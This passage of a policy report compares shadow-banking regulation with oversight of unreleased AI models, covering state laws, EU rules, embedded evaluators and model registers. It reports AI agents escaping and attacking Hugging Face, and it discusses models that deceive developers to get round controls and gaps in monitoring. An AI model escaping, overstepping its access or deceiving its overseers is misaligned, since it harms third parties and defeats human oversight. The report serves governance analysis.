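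Corrigan (2023), in *Shining a Light on Shadow Banks*, would go further by adding a test of economic exposure to the legal definition of a bank's affiliate. By late 2008, the largest American banks had promised more than $300 billion to conduits, enough to guarantee most of the conduits' debt. The conduits still did not count as affiliates, because the definition relied on ownership and control. Under Corrigan's test, any vehicle whose losses a bank had promised to absorb would come under the banking laws, including the limits on dealings between a bank and its affiliates.

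### Designating large nonbanks

Congress gave American regulators a more direct power after the 2008 crisis. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior financial officials, can designate a nonbank for supervision by the Federal Reserve if the firm's failure could threaten the financial system. *Complementary Macroprudential Regulation of Nonbank Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz) contrasts this with the council's other power, to address risky activities across many firms.

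The council used the first power on four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm. By October 2018 none of them remained designated. The council released GE Capital in 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018). MetLife challenged its designation in court and won.

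GE Capital's release from designation could count as a success, because the company had first sold much of its business. Designation may have encouraged it to become smaller and less dangerous. MetLife lost its designation without having to make a comparable change.

Politics also mattered. Steven Mnuchin, who chaired the council as Treasury secretary when it released Prudential, preferred to regulate activities and could veto any new designation. But the council can only recommend activity-based rules to other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* found that it had done so only once, in 2012, for money market funds. The responsible agency adopted reforms two years later. Moving from designation to activity-based regulation therefore replaced a binding power with a power to recommend. The council made designation harder in 2019 and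 easier again in 2023, and designated no other such company in between.

Designation might have worked better if it had lasted longer, but it has a basic weakness as a way to limit migration. The council designates firms one at a time, after they have grown large. Meanwhile, business can move to many smaller firms, none of which would threaten the financial system by failing alone.

### Reporting where the rules do not bind

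Regulators can also collect information from firms whose conduct they don't otherwise restrict. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act is the clearest example. Congress passed it in 1975 to reveal whether lenders were serving their communities, and in 1989 extended it to mortgage companies with no connection to a bank. Although the law wasn't designed to track shadow banking, Buchak and colleagues later used its data to measure how much of the market shadow banks had gained. Reporting did not slow that growth and should not be expected to.

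The reports cover applications that lenders refused as well as loans they made. Dou and colleagues needed the refusals for their study because a bank's lending can fall when it becomes stricter or when fewer people apply, and a list of completed loans can't distinguish the two. The reports also show whether a lender sold a loan in the year of approval, but they omit later sales.

Conduits had no comparable public record, so Acharya and colleagues assembled a record from Moody's ratings reports on 938 conduits and from 777,758 transactions recorded by the company that settled them. The ratings reports existed because money market funds, the main buyers, could buy only highly rated paper. If conduits had raised money from investors who didn't need ratings, the economists would have had much less data.

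### Costs, new gaps and reversals

Each of these designs has drawbacks. Banks that consolidated more assets in 2010 became less willing to approve mortgages, particularly risky ones. This may have prevented some bad loans, but it also denied loans to some families who could have repaid them. Mortgage reporting requires staff and software, which is hardest for small lenders. Regulators greatly expanded the required data in 2015, and in 2018 Congress exempted many small banks and credit unions from reporting the new items. The exemption did not cover small nonbanks, so some lenders inside the perimeter now report less mortgage data than some outside it.

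Market participants also look for the next gap. Di Lucido and colleagues find a recurring pattern in American banking history. Firms outside the regulatory perimeter begin to compete with banks. The banks demand rules for their competitors or lighter rules for themselves, and then a scandal or crisis often leads lawmakers to expand the perimeter. Lawmakers often let existing firms continue under the old terms, which leaves gaps in the new perimeter from the start.

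A newer way for banks to reduce capital requirements is the synthetic risk transfer, in which a bank keeps a group of loans on its balance sheet but pays investors to cover some of the losses. Consolidation has no effect because the loans are already on the balance sheet. According to Osberghaus, these deals covered more than €300 billion of euro area banks' corporate loans in 2024, five times as much as in 2018. They may be much less dangerous than conduits if the investors can cover their share of the losses. But if those investors borrow from banks to finance the deals, some of the risk could return to the banking system.

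A strict rule can also weaken without a vote to repeal it. In 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks. GlobalCapital's *EBA plans could cut benefits of synthetic securitization* reports that CaixaBank, a large Spanish bank, could complete a €2 billion synthetic deal in early 2016 only because the European Central Bank supervised it instead of the Bank of Spain. By 2024, banks had used such deals to transfer the risk on about 5% of outstanding corporate credit in Spain and about 7% in Portugal.

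## Do AI laws reach models that are never released?

Laws in California and New York require the largest AI developers to tell state officials about the risks of models they use only in-house. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The requirement is similar to the mortgage reporting that let American economists follow home loans to lenders that bank rules did not restrict. But officials receive only a confidential summary of the risks from in-house use, while developers must also publish a report when they release a model.

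The table shows what four laws and bills require of a large developer at each stage.

| Law | From training onwards | When the developer uses a model internally | When it releases a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents to the state | Send the state a confidential risk summary, about every three months | Publish a transparency report |
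| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration with the state | As in California, on a schedule the state accepts | Publish a transparency report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess risks throughout the life of a model the Act covers | Probably covered if the use is in the EU; regulators get a general framework | Give regulators a detailed report on the model |
| Proposed US federal bill | Hand over code, data and weights if the government asks | No further duty | Comply first, or the release is illegal |

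### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to a company as soon as it starts training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. According to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

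A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The law allows the office to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

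When a developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses, the results of risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in software, so giving selected partners that kind of access probably counts as deployment. A developer must therefore publish the report even if the model has only a few customers, but doesn't have to if it has none.

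Employees are one of the few other sources of information about internal models. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed it. An engineer outside this group who sees an internal model misbehave has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press, as Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI did.

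### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten act copies most of California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

New York's law differs from California's mostly by giving state officials more power. In the text published by the New York State Senate, a developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries. Officials may share the summaries with other government bodies and can add reporting requirements without a new law. A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It must also file a statement identifying itself before it develops, deploys or operates a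 frontier model in New York, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

That statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, but the law does not require the company to list its models in it. New York's act also has no whistleblower section, and it applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A lab could therefore keep an internal model outside the act by training and using it entirely outside New York.

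### Use "for own use" in the European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, which seems to leave out a model that stays in-house. Kwon and Casper, who examined the four texts as they stood in January 2026, describe how the Act could still cover such a model indirectly. The Act also applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals (explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market. Staff usually need a model connected to tools and company data, which means building it into a system. On this reading, the Act would cover most internally deployed models.

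This reading was still untested in January. A recital can guide how a law is interpreted but can't create a duty by itself. The use must also take place in the EU, so a lab that runs a model only for staff in San Francisco may have no obligations to European regulators until it offers the model in Europe.

The Act's exemptions for research are limited. One covers systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, such as models with deliberately planted flaws for safety experiments. Kwon and Casper think an AI agent that helps build the company's next commercial model should not qualify. A separate exemption covers research and testing before a system goes into service, and it ends once the company starts using the system for real work.

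The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how the companies that sign it can meet their duties for the most capable models. They must assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. The detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results is due only when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal models, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's processes. That is hard to reconcile with their own reading of the recital, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, it should arguably trigger the detailed report too.

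### The proposed federal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would let the US Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is far more than either state receives. Companies developing advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce would have to cooperate, whether or not they release it.

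The bill penalizes a developer that hasn't complied by banning it from deploying its model, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could use a powerful model internally for years, in technical violation of the duty to cooperate, without the ban ever affecting it.

### How well do the duties on internal use work?

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how these texts treat internal deployment. The texts' scope is unclear, systems are assessed at fixed points even though they keep changing, and regulators can't find out for themselves which systems exist.

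Kwon and Casper fairly object that neither state defines "extensive" internal use, but the word matters less than they imply. It appears only where the laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The regular summaries and the duty to manage internal risks apply to any internal use. A bigger weakness may be that a developer must summarise "any assessment" it makes, so the summaries depend heavily on how often its own framework calls for an assessment.

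Timing is a more serious problem. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before any partner got it. If summaries are due every 91 days, and a model's start date has nothing to do with the filing dates, the chance that a filing date falls within those 42 days is 42 ÷ 91, or 46%. More than half the time, officials would get no scheduled summary until the model had left the lab. They might still read about that period afterwards, but too late to do anything about it.

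A model can also change a lot through small updates. Suppose a company's framework counts an update as significant only if it raises the model's score on some test by at least 5%. Twelve weekly updates of 4% each would raise the score by 60% (1.04^12 = 1.60) without any of them counting as significant. The EU's code is somewhat better because it lists events that call for a reassessment, such as giving a model more tools or more computing power. But the company still judges whether its earlier safety case has been materially weakened.

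The third gap is partly circular, because a regulator must know that a company has trained a large enough model before it can demand the information that would show this. This hardly matters for OpenAI or Anthropic, because regulators already know the laws apply to them. It is more of a problem with little-known developers and with particular models inside well-known labs. New York's register helps only with the little-known developers. Neither state gives officials a technical means of checking whether a summary is accurate.

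### Compliance so far

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 concerned a model that OpenAI had released. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, according to Fortune. Outsiders could make that allegation because they could examine both the framework and the released model. They would have had much less evidence if OpenAI had used the model only in-house.

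The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the first major test of the incident rules for internal models. Mission Local reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part. Yet Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

SB 53 has four categories of critical incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights and death or injury results;
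- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

LawAI, a legal research group, found that only the last category could apply to the attack, because the first three require serious harm to have already happened. It doubted that even the last one applied. New York uses the same four categories, so its shorter deadline would not have made the attack reportable. The EU code's reference to serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better, provided the Act covered the models involved.

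OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Even under a stricter rule, a reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have started until OpenAI made that connection.

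OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. The state's attorney general opened an investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Officials acted on an internal model's behaviour, but only after the model had harmed another company and the incident had become public.

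Nobody outside the state government can tell whether developers have filed good internal-use summaries, or filed them at all. California's first annual report on critical incidents is due from January 2027, but its details will be anonymised and the law doesn't require it to cover the summaries. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, says California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

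### Federal access before release

Unlike the state laws, the June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary federal vetting of up to 30 days before a release. Officials may get to examine the model itself, and they would learn more from that than from a written summary. But the vetting is designed around an upcoming release, so a lab that plans to keep a model in-house has no obvious point at which to submit it.

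A 30-day government review need not cause a delay. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for more than 30 days before giving it to partners, and a review could have run during that time. With GPT-5.6, however, the White House went beyond testing and asked OpenAI to limit the launch, which delayed public access by 13 days.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in October Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, partly because the government had also used export controls against Anthropic's models that June. California Governor Gavin Newsom makes the opposite complaint, that Washington leaves companies to regulate themselves. Both descriptions are partly right, because no law obliges a developer to take part, but one that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight may not feel free to refuse.

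The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Without that information, the public can't judge how officials decide that a model is ready.

### Do release duties discourage release?

*Beware delaying public deployment* lists the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the measures that could delay public releases and so widen the gap between internal and public models. Each imposes some duties only at release. The more burdensome those duties are, the stronger the incentive to delay release.

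The transparency requirements in California and New York are a small burden on developers. A developer can publish the required report on the day of release, without waiting for anyone's approval. It can use the system card it would probably have written anyway, and it can redact trade secrets. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size are unlikely to keep a model off the market, but they are also a weak reason to comply.

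The European duties take more work, since a developer must prepare a detailed report and keep it current. A company that found this too much work could withhold the model from Europe and sell it elsewhere, which would cost less than withholding it from everyone. The federal bill would create the strongest incentive to keep a model internal, because a developer that did so could avoid the bill's main penalty.

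According to the essay, proposed liability for substantial harm might similarly delay release without affecting internal use, because internal use causes no direct harm. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, and California's lawsuit suggests that internal use can lead to legal trouble too.

But a lab needs revenue to pay its computing bills, and it risks losing customers to a competitor if it holds a good model back for long. A few weeks of paperwork is a small burden by comparison.

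The essay names no lab that withheld a model to avoid a reporting duty, and the best-known cases have other explanations. Safety concerns account for the decisions on Mythos Preview and the two Astra models. GPT-5.6 is the closest case, but the White House made a request about one model and did not impose a duty on every release. A company might not admit to avoiding a disclosure rule, so this motive can't be ruled out, but these cases suggest it has been minor so far.

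### Moving the trigger earlier

California may start to treat internal models more like released ones. In November 2026, the state published recommendations for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Because the testing would cover training and development, a developer could not avoid it by keeping its model in-house. The recommendations would also widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

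Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut them down promptly. Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, now calls the veto a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The new recommendations are not law. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of the legislature vote to treat them as urgent. A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. At the 2026 pace of development, a lab could build and use several generations of internal models before then.

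## Which forms of oversight work on models that are not public?

Outsiders have begun to examine unreleased models without new laws, under agreements with the companies that built them. The evaluation group METR has gone furthest, publishing reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 that drew on nonpublic company information.

### What METR saw and concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable was an internal system that Anthropic calls only "Model 2", which was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall.

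For METR's small October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, which gets weaker as a reason with every new model. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods behind the low rating would detect a higher risk if there were one.

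Anthropic opened far more of its records to METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and data on how staff used AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

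METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by comparing progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It measured progress using AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
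| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. The split is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

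A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

### What the internal records added

Someone with only public data could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. METR could put those models on the same timeline because it knew when each had become available to most Anthropic employees, whereas the public has no date for a model that is never released.

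METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The company's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

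The October review found a similar difference. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report.

An evaluator learns less from ordinary testing before a release. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that progress was roughly on trend, based partly on a little extra evidence that Anthropic had shared.

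### What still depended on the company

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

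Readers therefore know that METR found the hidden evidence persuasive, but they can't judge it themselves. That matters because METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

More access seems to have led to more secrecy. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and could assess each of five redactions. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, although it could have vetoed the entire review. The November assessment used raw internal data, which is better evidence but also more useful to a competitor.

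Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information. METR neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa, so it had to rely on the scores in the company's records.

Anthropic has since started giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

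Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that it has close social ties, which it discloses, to people at AI companies. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority it has granted.

In May, METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind it. An evaluator that merely protected the company would be unlikely to do that. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Anthropic can dismiss METR if it dislikes the findings, which a bank can't do to its supervisors, and METR can't order Anthropic to stop using a model.

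Other companies have also given evaluators access, on narrower terms. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed METR to test internal models for a joint report in 2026, and each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

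METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover misaligned behaviour only in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is valuable because readers then know where to be suspicious.

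### Rules for the whole developer

All of this access is voluntary, though a law could make some of it compulsory. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such a law should apply to the large developer as a whole instead of to particular models or uses. Its sample text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development. A covered company's duties can extend to everything risky it does, including internal use, security and staff vetting.

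Thresholds based on training compute miss some capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. A lab might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a successor with too little compute to reach the threshold. A threshold based on a dangerous ability would have a worse effect, because it would give developers a reason not to look for that ability.

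Some risks also come from what a developer combines with a model. If a developer uses an internal model to trade on financial markets, for example, the danger depends partly on the model, but also on the staff, strategies and other systems the developer uses with it. A regulator who can examine only the model would miss those other factors.

Ball and Ramakrishnan cite financial supervision as a precedent, since bank and insurance rules often depend on a firm's type and size. As with bank rules, activity can still move to firms the law doesn't cover. Z.ai, whose GLM models gained a lot of traffic in June, spent $216 million on research computing over a recent twelve-month period. Salaries and other costs would add to that, but the total could easily stay below $1 billion, and the company is in Beijing anyway.

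The proposal also doesn't specify what a covered company would have to disclose, so a law could use this trigger and require only an annual letter. Still, evaluators too are moving toward assessing each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, as METR (2025) planned to do.

### Regular reports on internal models

In a 2025 primer from Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues recommended that companies set written rules on who may use an internal model and for what, create a body to oversee that use, and share key information with selected outsiders, including governments. A regulator could make that sharing a regular report that lists each internal model, when staff began using it, and what it is used for.

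A register of internal models could let officials see which models labs use, as mortgage reporting let them see American home lending. They would notice if a lab moved its research to a new model, even if no rule limited the move. Current state laws require summaries of assessed risks, not lists of models, and those summaries may leave some models out.

Charnock and colleagues' task-based definition would suit such a register. It would include a public model that also does AI research inside the lab, where it may run with fewer safeguards and with much more computing power than any customer can buy.

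A register of internal models is hard to verify because the company fills it in and no outsider holds a matching record. A mortgage report, by contrast, can be checked with the borrower and usually against a public property record. Embedded assessors could check a sample of the register's entries, and employees could report missing ones. METR recommended much stronger whistleblower protections in 2025 for a similar reason, so that the public could trust labs to follow their stated policies.

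### Cloud and chip suppliers

Cloud hosts do have their own records. Heim and colleagues proposed that these hosts help enforce AI rules by verifying customers' identities, keeping records of large computing jobs, checking some of what customers report and, in some cases, cutting off customers who break the rules. The identity checks come from banking. The wider idea resembles requiring a bank to hold more capital when it finances a conduit, because in both cases officials reach a hidden activity through a supplier they already regulate.

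A host can't easily tell from a customer's computing load alone whether ten thousand chips are serving a released model to the public or running an unreleased one for research. The customer's code and data would show which, but the customer has good reason to keep them confidential.

Google and other developers that run their own data centres leave a bigger gap, because no independent host can report on them. Chip makers know about the original sale, but a buyer can move the chips, rent them out or lie about their destination.

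Supplier reports are also much better at detecting a large training run than private use of a finished model. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for running Kimi K3. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations per second, a group running the model on 64 chips around the clock would take about 50 years to reach 10^26 operations, so a reporting rule with that threshold would never detect the group. A threshold low enough to detect it would also cover ordinary universities and companies, and officials would have to search a huge number of reports for the few that mattered.

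### Agreements between countries

A foreign regulator could avoid some of this work by accepting an assessment the developer's home regulator has already made. Bank supervisors do something similar when they apply another country's capital buffer to their own banks. That system works partly because the host country sets a single figure, such as 2%, that foreign supervisors can copy. AI regulators have not agreed on a comparable measure of risk.

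The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is a first step towards cooperation. Its signatories include six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They did not agree on deadlines or common risk limits.

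The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two countries that control most frontier computing power, the signatory governments can mostly share only what companies volunteer. Even under a stronger agreement, a home regulator would need information to share. California receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but its law has no provision for passing them to a foreign government.

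### Limits on the internal-public gap

A rule could also limit how far a lab's internal models may get ahead of its public ones. annawang's waiting period and the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, described earlier, would delay internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further in a footnote about models that can do all or nearly all of AI research. It suggests that the best policy would be for companies to release such a model to the public before using it for their own AI research.

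Outsiders could then test a model before the lab used it to build its successor, and the lab would no longer get a private research advantage by holding the model back. The closest counterpart in finance is consolidation, which gave banks much less to gain from moving loans into a conduit.

The obvious problem with this rule is misuse. To use Mythos Preview for AI research on 24 February, Anthropic would also have had to give the public a model with unusual hacking ability, 42 days before even the selected partners received it. The author replies that a model too dangerous to use or release might be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it. That argument applies better to a model close to taking control of a company than to one that is mainly good at finding software flaws.

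The author also concedes that internal use may help a company find out whether a model is misaligned, but would prefer the company to use the model first in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

A lab could technically comply with the rule by releasing a restricted public version of its model. If that version blocked frontier AI research, as Anthropic already tries to do with its public models, outsiders couldn't test the ability the rule is about. The rule also can't work without a reliable register or an assessor inside the lab, because somebody has to know when internal research use began.

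### A model withheld for four months

Suppose a Californian lab lets its staff use a new model for AI research from day 0 and releases it to the public on day 120. Nothing goes wrong in between, so no incident report is due. The table compares existing arrangements with the proposed designs, assuming that a regulator has made each design compulsory and that the register requires monthly reports.

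| Design | Who learns something | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's present summaries | State officials | Risks the lab has assessed, perhaps without naming the model | First filing by day 91 |
| Embedded assessors | The assessors, then the public | How capable the model is and how staff use it, with redactions for the public | Assessors within days, the public months later |
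| Duties on the whole developer | The regulator | Whatever the law requires | From day 0, whatever the model's size |
| Monthly register of internal models | The regulator | That the model exists, who uses it and for what | By day 30 |
| Reports from the cloud host | The host, then the regulator | A change in computing load, without the reason | Near day 0, or never if the lab owns its servers |
| Recognition between countries | Foreign regulators | A copy of what the home regulator has | After the home regulator |
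| The Paris Call | Probably nobody | Nothing, without a serious incident | Never |
| Release before research use | Everyone | Whatever they can test | Before any research use |

If California's summaries are due every 91 days, a four-month period always contains at least one filing date and has about a one-in-three chance of containing two ((120 − 91) ÷ 91 = 32%). The 42 days of Mythos Preview, by contrast, could easily have contained none. But even with a filing date in the period, officials would still have to recognise the new model from a summary that does not have to describe it.

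Embedded assessors would learn the most, but the public might still have to wait until the model's release to see their findings. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days after the 15 July coverage date. At that pace, an assessment of the lab's models as of day 0 would come out between day 97 and day 113, and an assessment as of day 30 would come out after the model's release.

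The delay matters more when progress is fast. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, four months bring as much progress as 7.6 months did before. By the time the public reads a verdict on the model, the lab could already be using a successor that the model helped build. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the same problem with Model 2, which Anthropic was already using internally when it wrote its August report.

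Some of the designs would compensate for each other's weaknesses. If a lab left the model off its register, its cloud host might report a jump in computing load that no listed model explained, and an assessor could then ask what had caused it. None of the three would be enough alone, because the host wouldn't know the reason for the jump, the register might be wrong, and an assessor with no outside information might not know what to ask for.

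If a rule required labs to release a model before using it for AI research, the lab in the example would have to release the model at the start or keep it out of AI research for four months. The lab could still use the model for sales, accounting or its own investments, and outsiders would learn nothing about those uses from the rule.

### What no current design reaches

None of these designs can reveal how someone uses an open-weight model on a private computer. No developer or cloud host is involved in running it, and a small model needs no unusual hardware that chip records might show. A register of internal models would list the model before its weights are published, but not the copies other people run afterward.

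Several other channels are nearly as hard to oversee. Western regulators have no way to oversee internal models in Chinese labs. When someone resells access to an American model, identity checks cover the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on hardware they already control.

A government's best opportunity to oversee an open-weight model comes before publication, when it can still require the developer to test the model and share the results. It gets that opportunity only once per model, and only if it has authority over the developer.
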